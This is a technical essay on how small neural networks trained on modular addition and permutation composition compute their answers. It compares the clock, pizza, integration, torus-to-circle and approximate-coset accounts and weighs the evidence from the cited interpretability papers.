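Any pattern over the numbers 0 to 112 can be written as a sum of waves, with 56 possible frequencies. Only six of these were strong in the embeddings of Nanda and colleagues' network, and later layers significantly used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Waves at those five frequencies reproduced the weights from the neurons to the scores with an error under 0.55%. Of the 512 neurons, 433 responded mostly to a single frequency. The clock's formula, summed over the five frequencies, explained 95% of the variance in the scores.

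The researchers also removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, which is lower when the network gives the right answer more confidently. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. Removing the cosine and sine directions for all five frequencies from the neurons' output raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 expected from guessing. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, used three or four frequencies each and behaved the same way.

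This is very good evidence that the networks work on circles at a few frequencies, but weaker evidence that they multiply, because removing a circle would damage any algorithm that used it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that the earlier analysis described the inputs and outputs of the layer of neurons but didn't explain how the layer turns one into the other.

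### Averaging points

Zhong and colleagues trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gives a and b the same weight whatever their values. Constant attention can only add the two embeddings, so it removes the network's easiest way to multiply them. The second network still learned the task perfectly, and its embeddings still formed circles.

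The pizza is their account of how it does this. The network averages the two points, which gives

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b)=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}2\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}2,\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}2\right).$$

The average lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b. The lines for the different answers cut the disc into slices like a pizza, and the network has to tell which slice the average is in. But each line runs through two opposite slices, so the same answer can appear on either side of the centre. Doubling the angle solves this, because directions half a turn apart become the same direction. After the doubling, the score for c is

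$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}2\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The neurons can double an angle without multiplying two inputs. Zhong and colleagues note that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In trained networks, many neurons share the work. Yip and colleagues found that a neuron that responds most to averages at an angle θ gives most support to answers at the angle 2θ. The neurons' preferred angles are spread fairly evenly round the circle, so their combined output approximates an integral:

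$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}2+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos w(a+b-c).$$

In the network studied most closely, the neurons' sum came within 3% to 5% of the integral. So the doubling is well understood, at least for networks with constant attention.

### A worked case modulo 13

With n = 13 and a single circle of frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are about 27.7° apart, so 9 sits at about 249° and 7 at about 194°. The clock adds these angles to get 443°, which is the same direction as 83°, where 3 sits. This is the correct answer, since 9 + 7 is 3 modulo 13.

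The pizza averages the two points and gets (−0.66, −0.59), at an angle of about 222°. Doubling that angle gives 443° again. The average is 0.89 from the centre, so the right answer scores 0.89 instead of the clock's 1.

Now replace 7 with 3, which sits at 83°, nearly opposite 9. The right answer is 12. The average is (−0.12, 0.03), only 0.12 from the centre. Its direction is still right, but every score shrinks with it:

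| Pair | Right answer | Clock: right answer, best wrong answer | Pizza: right answer, best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 7 | 3 | 1.00, 0.89 | 0.89, 0.78 |
| 9 and 3 | 12 | 1.00, 0.89 | 0.12, 0.11 |

The clock's scores are the same for both pairs. The pizza gets both answers right, but for 9 and 3 the right answer leads by only about 0.01, and a little noise elsewhere in the network could put a wrong answer ahead. With an even modulus, the pizza can fail. On a twelve-hour circle, 1 and 7 average to the exact centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the first pair sums to 8 and the second to 10.

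### Why the networks use several circles

Two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. On a circle with frequency 5, the pizza's factor for 9 and 3 is 0.57. Adding the scores from the two circles gives the right answer a score of 0.69 and the best wrong answer 0.41, so the lead grows from 0.01 to 0.28.

The clock has no weak pairs, but it also benefits from several frequencies, because on any one circle some wrong answers sit very close to the right one. In Nanda and colleagues' network, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two scores rules it out. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores 0.994 and 0.961 at those frequencies, so the network needs frequency 52, where that answer scores −0.56, to lower its total.

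Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of the circles in the embeddings. With one circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of its answers right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the pizza account predicts. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. With the same number of components, the network with ordinary attention got every answer right. Even with one circle, its accuracy didn't depend on the difference between a and b.

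The constant-attention network had another way to repair weak pairs. Each of its three main circles had a companion with twice the frequency. Two points that are nearly opposite on a circle are close together on its companion. The average of the companion's two points is

$$\cos w(a-b)\,\big(\cos w(a+b),\ \sin w(a+b)\big),$$

which already has the angle that the network wants, so no doubling is needed. The factor cos w(a − b) is close to −1 for a nearly opposite pair, and the network subtracts this term instead of adding it. In the modulo 13 example, subtracting half of it changes the right answer's score from 0.89 to 0.60 for 9 and 7, and from 0.12 to 0.61 for 9 and 3. The weak pair is no longer weak.

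### Telling a clock from a pizza

Zhong and colleagues wanted to classify many networks automatically, and proposed two measures.

Gradient symmetricity compares how a small change to the embedding of a affects the network's scores with how the same change to the embedding of b affects them. In the pizza algorithm, the two embeddings matter only through their sum, so both changes have the same effect. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing the embedding of a depends on the embedding of b. The measure is 1 when the two effects always point in the same direction. It was 0.99 for the constant-attention network and 0.33 for the other network.

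Distance irrelevance measures how much the scores of right answers vary among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to how much they vary overall. In a pizza, pairs with the same difference should have nearly the same score, so the measure should be low. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the other. Zhong and colleagues treat a low value as the decisive sign of a pizza and use gradient symmetricity mainly to rule out the clock.

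Both measures are less direct than they sound. A network with constant attention passes on little besides the sum of the embeddings, so its gradients would be nearly symmetric whatever its later layers did with that sum. A perfect clock gives every right answer the same score, so distance irrelevance has no variation to divide up. The value of 0.85 therefore reflects how the network departs from the clock formula. Zhong and colleagues found an unexpected dependence on a + b, which they attribute to an imperfect last step. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later applied both measures to many more networks, neither measure always separated the networks with constant attention from those with learned attention.

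A comparison of the formulas with the scores gives more convincing evidence. When one circle was isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores at each of the three main frequencies, while the clock formula explained about 75%.

### Turning attention up and down

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues blended constant and ordinary attention in proportions ranging from all constant to all ordinary. By their measures, networks with mostly constant attention were pizzas and those with mostly ordinary attention were clocks, with a fairly sharp change in between. In wider networks, the change came at a higher share of ordinary attention. The researchers suggest that extra width helps the other layers more than it helps attention.

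The architecture influences the result but doesn't completely determine it. A very wide network with fully ordinary attention, found after several tries, met the paper's definition of a pizza. A network with ordinary attention also showed a pizza-like pattern early in training, which gradually disappeared.

The choice between clock and pizza covers only a minority of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained, because the plots behind these findings leave out networks whose embeddings were not close enough to circles. Only 34% of the one-layer networks met this criterion, and the share was between 6% and 12% among networks with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of those networks for later study.

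### Clock scores without the clock's steps

Yip and colleagues fitted the two formulas to the complete scores of a network with constant attention. The clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the pizza formula 86%, even though the network's attention couldn't multiply anything.

The cause was a weaker wave that most neurons carried at twice their main frequency, which strengthened the scores of nearly opposite pairs, as in the modulo 13 example. When the researchers looked only at the part of the neurons' output that comes from taking absolute values, the pizza formula explained 99% and the clock formula 85%. Zhong and colleagues had concluded that the companion circles play little part in the final predictions, because accuracy stayed at 99.7% without them. Both findings can be right, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest, while the fit also depends on how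 far it is ahead.

This weakens part of the original case for the clock. A pure pizza's scores at one frequency would match the clock formula to about 81%, so Nanda and colleagues' figure of 95% is evidence against a pure pizza but not against a pizza with companions. "Clock" can mean a formula for the scores or a way of computing them, and a network can fit the formula without computing the scores that way.

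### Different networks, or different accounts of one network

The clock and the pizza are often cited as evidence that neural networks lack a single algorithm. That could mean that different networks learn different algorithms for the same task, or that one network has two correct accounts. Only the second would count against the view that each trained network implements one algorithm.

Zhong and colleagues argued that some networks use the clock algorithm and others use the pizza algorithm, and they designed their measures to decide which account fits which network. If they are right, each network still implements one algorithm.

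The second claim requires two accounts of the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls two explanations conflicting if they share a goal and a way of simplifying the network but propose different computations. The clock and the pizza conflict in this sense when both are applied to the same circle in the same network. Under the clock, the right answer's score stays the same when a − b changes, but under the pizza it shrinks as the points for a and b move apart, so at least one account is false of that circle.

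The evidence that one network can contain both clock and pizza circuits, which might support the second claim, is thinner than McCracken and colleagues suggest. They write that the 2023 work showed this, and take it to suggest that mechanisms aren't unique. Zhong and colleagues' conference abstract does mention networks that learn "multiple different solutions in parallel", but the paper demonstrates in detail only several copies of the pizza at different frequencies. It describes mixtures of clock and pizza as possible hybrids. The researchers raise this possibility because the change between the two types is gradual, and note that some circles could work as clocks and others as pizzas.

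One account would cover even a confirmed hybrid. The network would use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others, then add the scores. The clock and the pizza would each describe part of that algorithm, just as sorting and counting each describe part of the network that does both side by side.

The two accounts come close to nesting in one respect. After the doubling, the pizza holds a point at the angle w(a + b), at some distance from the centre. Without the distance, this is exactly what the clock holds. On a single circle, the distance doesn't affect which answer wins unless the average is at the exact centre. With several circles, the distances determine how much each circle counts. If a researcher replaces the point on one circle with the point from another pair of inputs, the circles favour different answers, and the distances help decide which answer wins. An account without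 them would predict the results of some of these interventions incorrectly.

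## Whether later accounts of the same networks replace, absorb or rival the clock and the pizza

Three later accounts describe the networks that the clock and the pizza were meant to explain. Yip and colleagues explain how a layer of neurons doubles an angle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues classify the shapes that the networks' internal values form. McCracken and colleagues describe the whole network as combining several rough estimates of where the answer lies. These accounts are mostly finer or coarser versions of the pizza. The clock is harder to defend, although part of it still holds.

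### How a layer of neurons doubles an angle

In the pizza account, each neuron supports answers at twice the angle of the averages it responds to most. For example, averages at 30° and 210°, which lie in opposite slices, should both lead to 60°, because twice 210° is 420°, a full turn plus 60°.

| Neuron's preferred angle | Answer angle it supports | Output for average at 30° | Output for average at 210° |
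|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0.87 | 0 |
| 72° | 144° | 0.74 | 0 |
| 144° | 288° | 0 | 0.41 |
| 216° | 72° | 0 | 0.99 |
| 288° | 216° | 0 | 0.21 |

We can treat each neuron's support as an arrow that points at the angle in the second column and is as long as the neuron's output. The sum of the arrows points at about 59° in both cases.

Yip and colleagues draw each neuron as a rectangle under a curve, as in the school method for estimating an area. The neuron's response sets the rectangle's height, and its weights set the width. With more neurons, the sum of the rectangles' areas gets closer to the integral.

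One can check the doubling by running the layer on all 3,481 pairs of inputs, but that takes no understanding of how the layer works. Yip and colleagues therefore looked for a guarantee they could compute from the weights alone, in a number of steps proportional to the number of weights. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so the curve can't stray far from the top of a narrow rectangle, and adding up the largest possible gaps limits the total error. For the four circles of their main network, they proved limits between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, while the measured errors were 3% to 5%. The limits are loose because errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and they don't know how to calculate that cancellation without much more computation.

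They repeated the analysis on 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. Those 100 networks had 358 circles in total, and on 82% of the circles the measured errors were all below 10%. Numerical integration therefore describes most networks with constant attention well, but not all of them.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tested the same step in a network of 512 neurons trained to add modulo 23. They replaced the neurons' ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, but fell to about 4%, the rate expected from guessing, with x or x³. Every function that worked has a component that gives the same output for a number and its negative, and x and x³ have none. The doubling account predicts this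 result, because two averages in opposite slices differ only in sign.

He and colleagues also worked out what the pizza's weak pairs cost a network that uses every frequency equally. They replaced ReLU with squaring, which is easier to analyse. The score at one frequency then contains

$$\cos^2\frac{w(a-b)}2\,\cos w(a+b-c)=\tfrac12\cos w(a+b-c)+\tfrac14\cos w(2a-c)+\tfrac14\cos w(2b-c),$$

so the wrong answers 2a and 2b get half as much support as the right one. Take 3 + 5 modulo 23. On a scale where most wrong answers score −1, the right answer, 8, scores 10.5, but 6 and 10 score 4.75 each. A clock wouldn't produce these secondary peaks.

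The pizza and integration accounts are nested, at least approximately. If we group all the neurons that serve one circle into a single variable, ignoring what each neuron contributed, the integration account becomes the pizza's doubling step. We can't recover the integration account from the pizza account, because the pizza account doesn't determine how many neurons serve each circle or how they are spaced.

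### Discs and doughnuts

McCracken and colleagues found that the input to a neuron in the first layer is usually close to the sum of two waves with the same frequency:

$$N(a,b)=\cos(wa+\varphi_a)+\cos(wb+\varphi_b).$$

They call this a simple neuron. Its phases, φ_a and φ_b, determine where the two waves peak. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues asked what shape the inputs to a whole group of simple neurons trace out as a and b vary. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, then

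$$\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\varphi)=\cos\varphi\,(\cos wa+\cos wb)-\sin\varphi\,(\sin wa+\sin wb).$$

Everything the group receives then depends on the two sums in brackets. These are twice the coordinates of the pizza's average, so the shape is a disc. They prove that if the phases aren't locked together in this way, the group receives four numbers, the coordinates of a's point and b's point. The shape is then a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the two points turns the torus into the disc.

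This addition discards less than one might think. For n = 59, the torus has 3,481 points, one for each ordered pair of inputs. The disc has 1,770, because with an odd modulus the sum of two points on a circle determines both points and leaves out only their order. The circle of answers has 59. Each shape follows from the one before it, so the three form a ladder. (These counts follow from the geometry; Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues don't give them.)

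To see which shape trained networks use, they examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the clock and the pizza. They looked for the few directions in which the neurons' inputs varied most for one circle in each network. Two directions accounted for over 99% of the variation in both networks, and the points filled a disc. The neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the mark of a pizza.

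They then surveyed networks of four types. Two were transformers, one with constant attention and one with learned attention. Of the two types without attention, one summed the embeddings of a and b, and the other placed them side by side. Two of the paper's appendices state that there were 703 networks of each type, or 2,812 in total, although the main text reads as if 703 were the total. For each neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most. In the first three types, these pairs lay mostly near the line a = b, which means the two phases were nearly equal. In networks with side-by-side embeddings, the pairs were scattered over the whole torus.

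The researchers compared the types with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They applied it to the positions of the strongest responses and to the two measures that Zhong and colleagues had designed to separate clocks from pizzas:

| What the researchers compared | Constant and learned attention | Summed embeddings and constant attention | Summed and side-by-side embeddings |
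|---|---|---|---|
| Position of strongest response | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.21 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.78 | 1.27 | 1.35 |

Constant and learned attention are very close by the first measure and far apart by the last. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues label the 0.78 a very strong difference, yet conclude that the two are "very close to each other under all metrics". The paper is also inconsistent about summed embeddings. The main text describes them as nearly the same as the two transformers, but an appendix cites the large distances in the second column as a sign that the transformers don't simply add vectors. The safest reading is that constant and learned attention lead to similar shapes in the first layer, but the networks differ in how their outputs depend on the two inputs.

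### What remains of the clock

The claim that the clock doesn't occur in practice rests partly on the theorem, but the theorem gives it little support because it assumes simple neurons, which already excludes the clock. A simple neuron adds a term in a to a term in b and never multiplies them, so no choice of phases could produce the clock's point at the angle w(a + b). The survey relies on the same assumption, since it uses the position of the strongest response to estimate two phases. It still provides some indirect evidence for the claim, because a clock neuron would respond equally to every pair with the same sum, so its strongest responses would not be expected to cluster near a = b.

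Better evidence comes from looking at neurons without assuming their form. The disc in the published "clock" network is one example. According to a third-party summary of the paper's ICLR 2026 version, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also measured how closely each layer matched each shape, on a scale from 0 to 1. With learned attention, the first layer's match was 0.97 for the disc and 0.01 for the clock's circle. The output scores' match was 0.002 for the disc and 0.94 for the circle.

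Judging by these numbers, the clock account seems wrong mainly about where the multiplication happens. It says that attention multiplies, so the neurons should receive a point on the circle, but in these networks they receive a point on a disc and the circle appears only after them. The same group, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, gives the clock this smaller role in a workshop abstract, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*. They report pizza neurons in the first layer, and clock interactions in the later layers and the scores, in both kinds of transformer.

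An appendix to the later paper goes further. It proposes that all four types of network approximate a single torus-to-circle map. If a's point has the coordinates (p, q) and b's point has the coordinates (r, s), the map is

$$(p,q,r,s)\mapsto(pr-qs,\ ps+qr).$$

With the cosines and sines filled in, this is exactly the clock's multiplication. Networks with side-by-side embeddings go from the torus straight to the circle, while the others pass through the disc. The clock's formula therefore still describes what the networks compute between the embeddings and the scores, even though they don't follow the clock's steps. Researchers who agree about how every network works can still disagree about whether the clock exists, because some use "clock" for the formula and others use it for the steps.

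The clock isn't completely absent even in the first layer. In networks with learned attention, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a few neurons whose input combines the simple form with a term that depends on a + b. They describe attention as a weak source of multiplication. The disc accounts for over 99% of the variation on the circle they examined, but that figure doesn't measure causal importance. Zhong and colleagues had found that when they kept a single circle in the embeddings of their "clock" network, its accuracy didn't depend on a − b. A pure pizza should do badly on nearly opposite points, so this network must also use something else, which could be the small multiplied term or companion circles like those that Yip and colleagues described. Removing the multiplied term could distinguish these possibilities. If the network then failed on nearly opposite pairs, the term would be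 part of the algorithm despite its size.

The clock misdescribes the steps in networks with constant attention, because their attention can't multiply. In networks with learned attention, it misdescribes most of the input to the neurons, and the pizza alone is probably an incomplete account.

### Approximate remainder classes

The disc and the torus describe one circle at a time, but McCracken and colleagues want an account of the whole network. They base it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder defines a class of numbers, and 10 is the only number in that range that belongs to both classes.

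A prime modulus has no such classes, so McCracken and colleagues loosen the definition. For a frequency f that shares no factor with n, they define the step size d as the number for which fd leaves remainder 1 modulo n. Moving from c to c + d then takes one step round the circle of frequency f. An approximate class around c (they call it an approximate coset) consists of the numbers within a few steps of c:

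$$\{c-k_1d,\ \dots,\ c-d,\ c,\ c+d,\ \dots,\ c+k_2d\}.$$

For example, 9 + 7 modulo 13 is 3. At frequency 1 the step size is 1, and the numbers within two steps of 3 are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. At frequency 5 the step size is 8, because 5 × 8 = 40, which is 1 modulo 13. The numbers within two steps of 3 are then 0, 8, 3, 11 and 6, so 3 is the only number in both classes.

McCracken and colleagues prove that a simple neuron in the first layer is active only on an approximate class, and that neurons in later layers respond to weighted combinations of these classes. Their proposed algorithm is a template that takes roughly log n random frequencies and, for each one, builds neurons whose phases pick out different approximate classes containing the answer. In an early version of the paper, they described previous solutions as "unified under" this algorithm. In the version published at NeurIPS in 2025,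 they make the stronger claim that those solutions "actually reflect" it.

The logarithm comes from a theorem about scores. Suppose the network uses m random frequencies, and the score for c is the sum of cos w(a + b − c) over them, so that the right answer scores m. The right answer leads every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

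Five frequencies are enough to give a 90% probability of a lead of a tenth of the maximum when n = 59, and nine are enough when n is a hundred times larger. Most of Yip and colleagues' networks, which add modulo 59, used three to five frequencies.

McCracken and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks with moduli of very different sizes, including primes, powers of two and numbers with many factors. In networks without attention and in both kinds of transformer, the number of frequencies grew with n, and a logarithm fitted the growth very well. This is good evidence that the pattern is general, but the theorem doesn't explain it, because it shows only that about log n frequencies are enough, and a network could use more. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn about n/2 frequencies. Adding a layer or a trainable embedding cuts the number sharply, and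 McCracken and colleagues don't know why. The theorem also assumes the clock's formula for the scores. A pizza's scores shrink for nearly opposite pairs, so the lead that the theorem guarantees doesn't carry over to it directly.

Their main evidence for simple neurons comes from replacing trained neurons with fitted waves. In networks of one to four layers without attention, the replacements preserved perfect accuracy over a wide range of training settings. In transformers, simple neurons were enough only for the first layer, and later layers also needed terms in a + b.

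Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks without attention to add modulo 97 and found that their input weights followed square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, instead of smooth cosines. Replacing the weights with ideal square waves at the input and cosines at the output gave 99.92% accuracy, and using cosines throughout gave 99.96%. The trained networks themselves scored 99.98%. This kind of test, which measures accuracy after replacing the weights, therefore can't show which shape the network uses.

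In another experiment, Swaroop trained networks on data in which 30% of the answers were wrong. These networks got only 0.40% of unseen pairs right, but when Swaroop read off their frequencies and phases and rebuilt the weights as ideal waves, accuracy rose to 95.8%. So an idealised description can solve the task even when the network it came from cannot. If replacing a network's weights with such a description preserves accuracy, that shows the description is sufficient for the task, but we need interventions to show that the network works the same way.

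Square waves are compatible with the template. Like a cosine, a square wave is positive on one half of the circle and negative on the other, so it still picks out a run of neighbouring numbers. In Swaroop's networks, the phase of a neuron's output was also the sum of its two input phases, which is the rule McCracken and colleagues build into simple neurons. He et al. found the same rule as a doubled phase, since their network gives both inputs the same phase.

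### A ladder or a fork

The remainder account is more abstract than both the clock and the pizza, because it doesn't specify how the network finds the classes. The clock and the pizza could be two accounts that nest under it but not in each other. But if the clock is true of some networks and the pizza of others, as Zhong and colleagues argued, each network has its own nested series of accounts, with the remainder account at the top. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right about the first layer, the networks mostly share a single series.

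The table applies the four verdicts to pairs of accounts. None of the papers uses these categories, so the verdicts are inferences from their results.

| Two accounts | Networks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clock and pizza, as steps on one circle | Constant attention | The clock is false |
| Clock and pizza, as steps on one circle | Learned attention | The clock is false of most of the first layer, and the pizza is probably incomplete |
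| Clock's formula and torus-to-circle map | Both | The same account |
| Numerical integration and pizza | Constant attention | Nested, with integration more detailed |
| Pizza and torus-to-circle map | Both | Nested, with the pizza more detailed |
| Torus-to-circle map and approximate remainders | Both | Nested on ordinary inputs, with the map more detailed |

For a network with constant attention, these accounts therefore nest in a single sequence, from numerical integration through the pizza, the torus-to-circle map and approximate remainders to "adds modulo n".

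The remainder account, at the top of the ladder, is weaker than the rest. A class gives only the answer's rough position on a circle, and the network adds graded scores instead of intersecting sets. This difference doesn't matter on ordinary inputs, but it does under intervention. In the modulo 13 example, suppose we keep the circle of frequency 1, where the answer is 3, and take the circle of frequency 5 from a run whose answer is 10. The numbers within two steps of 10 on that circle are 7, 2, 10, 5 and 0. The two classes now share both 2 and 5, and class membership alone can't separate them. Under the clock's formula, 2 scores 1.77 and 5 scores 1.45, so the network would answer 2. To predict this, the remainder account has to include distances within each class, which makes it close to the torus-to-circle map again.

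The template is still more specific than "adds modulo n", because it excludes a network that memorises a table and one that adds the numbers in the ordinary way and subtracts n if the sum is too large. It may also fail to cover some trained networks. Zhong and colleagues set aside most of their networks because the embeddings didn't form clean circles. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, found no such circle in a transformer with only 11,856 parameters, but still cites the clock and the pizza as two mechanisms for the same task. The template may, however, extend beyond addition modulo n. McCracken, Ayestas Hilgert and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary $p$ groups reveals algorithmic structure*, report a multidimensional version of it in networks that in effect add lists of numbers, with each entry taken modulo a prime.

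### When a frequency divides the modulus

If n is prime, every circle holds all the information about the answer. On ordinary inputs, the position of a + b at frequency 1 determines its position at frequency 5, and vice versa. Two circles can correspond to different answers only when a researcher intervenes on one of them. Descriptions of what different circles hold therefore distinguish between answers in the same way, so any two of these descriptions are comparable.

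This changes if n is not prime. When n = 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it carries only the remainder modulo 6, while a wave of frequency 6 carries only the remainder modulo 11. In general, a circle of frequency f carries the remainder modulo n/gcd(f, n). A network that used only frequencies 11 and 6 would have one part that adds modulo 6 and another that adds modulo 11, and the accounts of these parts would be incomparable in the same strong sense as "modulo 2" and "modulo 3" for the counter modulo 6. If n is a power of a prime, such as 64, the accounts can't be incomparable in this way, because one of any two such remainders always determines the other.

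The two accounts would also hold under interventions. As a smaller example, suppose n = 15 and a network has a circle of frequency 5, which carries the remainder modulo 3, and a circle of frequency 3, which carries the remainder modulo 5. If we take a run whose answer is 0 and replace its second circle with one from a run whose answer is 1, the highest score goes to 6, which has remainder 0 modulo 3 and 1 modulo 5. Each account correctly predicts its own remainder of the output, whatever happens to the other circle. Every combination of the two remainders belongs to some number, so one output can match both circles.

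This can fail with a third circle. If the network also has a circle of frequency 1, and that circle is left as it was in the first run, 0 scores 2.31 and 6 scores only 1.19, so the network answers 0. The account "this part adds modulo 5" predicted a remainder of 1, so it is wrong about the intervention. One could fix the account by treating all the circles together as a single variable for the sum modulo 5. But that version would pass the test in any network that adds modulo 15, so it would reveal very little about the steps.

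Trained networks seem to resemble the case with the third circle more than the clean one. McCracken and colleagues expected networks with composite moduli to learn the exact theorem, and with n = 66 every architecture was more likely to learn frequencies that share a factor with the modulus. But networks often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that shared no factor with 66. A circle for one of these other frequencies carries the full answer modulo 66, which determines the remainder modulo 6, so the contents of the two circles are nested. McCracken and colleagues also found no meaningful difference between the neurons for exact classes and those for approximate ones, so they dropped the exact theorem in favour of the approximate one.

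A network trained on modular addition could therefore have two correct, incomparable accounts of its inner steps, but none described so far clearly does. This would require a network with a composite modulus and only frequencies that divide it, or one whose other frequencies have too little influence to change the outcome of an intervention. Language models may be a more natural place to look, since people write numbers in base ten and 10 is 2 × 5. *A Geometric Calculator*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes neurons in the language model Llama that specialise in addition modulo 2 and others that specialise in addition modulo 5.

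## Whether disputes over permutation networks and language-model addition are of the same kind

Researchers have also proposed different algorithms for small networks that compose permutations and for large language models that add ordinary numbers. The permutation dispute went much like the one over the clock and pizza algorithms. A more detailed account now covers most of what both sides found, at least in about half of the networks tested. The accounts of language models mostly describe different parts of the computation, and researchers did their most detailed work on different models.

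### Composing two shuffles

A permutation is a rearrangement, such as a shuffle of a few cards. Composing two permutations means doing one and then the other. Five cards have 120 possible shuffles. The networks in dispute, which each have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, receive two of these shuffles and must output the single shuffle with the same effect. Addition modulo n is the same type of problem, because adding 3 and then 4 on a clock composes two rotations.

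Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices. A matrix is a grid of numbers that can stand for a rotation or a reflection, and the product of two matrices stands for doing one movement after the other. With three cards, for instance, the six shuffles correspond to the six ways of placing an equilateral triangle back on its own outline. If ρ(x) is the matrix for shuffle x, and xy means "y first, then x", the proposed algorithm has three steps:

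1. Look up ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(xy).
3. Give each candidate answer z the score trace(ρ(xy)ρ(z)⁻¹).

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is largest when the matrix represents no movement, which happens here when z is correct. For addition modulo n, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2 cos w(a+b−c), which is the clock's formula. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies how training produces such patterns and which parts of the theory for addition still hold when matrices replace waves.

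Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up and found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, apart from single numbers that track whether a shuffle is odd or even. They concluded that the neurons work with cosets. A coset is a certain kind of set of permutations, such as all the shuffles that move the card in place 3 to place 1. A typical neuron helps show that the answer is not in a particular coset.

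Suppose the first shuffle swaps places 1 and 2 and the second swaps places 2 and 3. The first shuffle leaves the card from place 3 where it was, and the second fills place 1 with the card already there, so no card moves from place 3 to place 1. The neuron for that move detects this by giving places 1, 2 and 3 values such as 1, 0 and −1, then subtracting the value of place 3 from that of place 1, which gives 1 − (−1) = 2. The difference would have been 0 if the first shuffle had left the card in the place the second shuffle takes from. ReLU also turns negative differences into 0, so one neuron misses some impossible moves and other neurons have to detect those.

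Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, explain where the values come from. The matrices move a small set of points among themselves; for three cards, these are the corners of the triangle. Each place corresponds to a corner, and its value is the corner's height along a fixed direction. The network has a neuron for every pair of corners, with all the neurons using the same direction, and it lowers the scores of answers that contain a ruled-out move. The points that Wu and colleagues extracted from networks trained on four cards were the corners of a tetrahedron.

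In the example, the neuron for the move from 3 to 1 outputs 2, those for "1 stays" and "3 stays" output 1 each, and the other six output 0. The six candidate answers then score as follows:

| Where the cards from places 1, 2 and 3 go | Total output against it | Score in Wu and colleagues' circuit | Score by trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 (right answer) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
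| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

The two sets of scores are close for a reason. Rearranging Wu and colleagues' formula gives

$$\text{score}(z)=\operatorname{trace}\big(\rho(x)\,K\,\rho(y)\,\rho(z)^{-1}\big),$$

where K is a matrix that stays the same for every pair of inputs. Without K, this would be exactly the score that Chughtai and colleagues proposed. So the layer does something very like multiplying the two matrices, but with a fixed matrix in between, and it does this by comparing heights.

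### The evidence for matrices and for cosets

Chughtai and colleagues examined one network for five cards. Traces for just two kinds of matrix explained 84.8% of the variance in its scores, and removing the rest didn't change the loss. In the three-card example, traces explain 80% of the variance in the circuit's scores, so K may account for part of the unexplained variance here. They could recover ρ(xy) almost perfectly from the neurons. Removing the directions that carry ρ(xy) for the more important kind of matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the 4.79 expected from guessing. Removing the directions for ρ(x) and ρ(y) from the neurons' output made no difference.

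This is good evidence that the neurons' output contains the product, but like the original analysis of the clock, it doesn't show how the ReLU neurons produce it.

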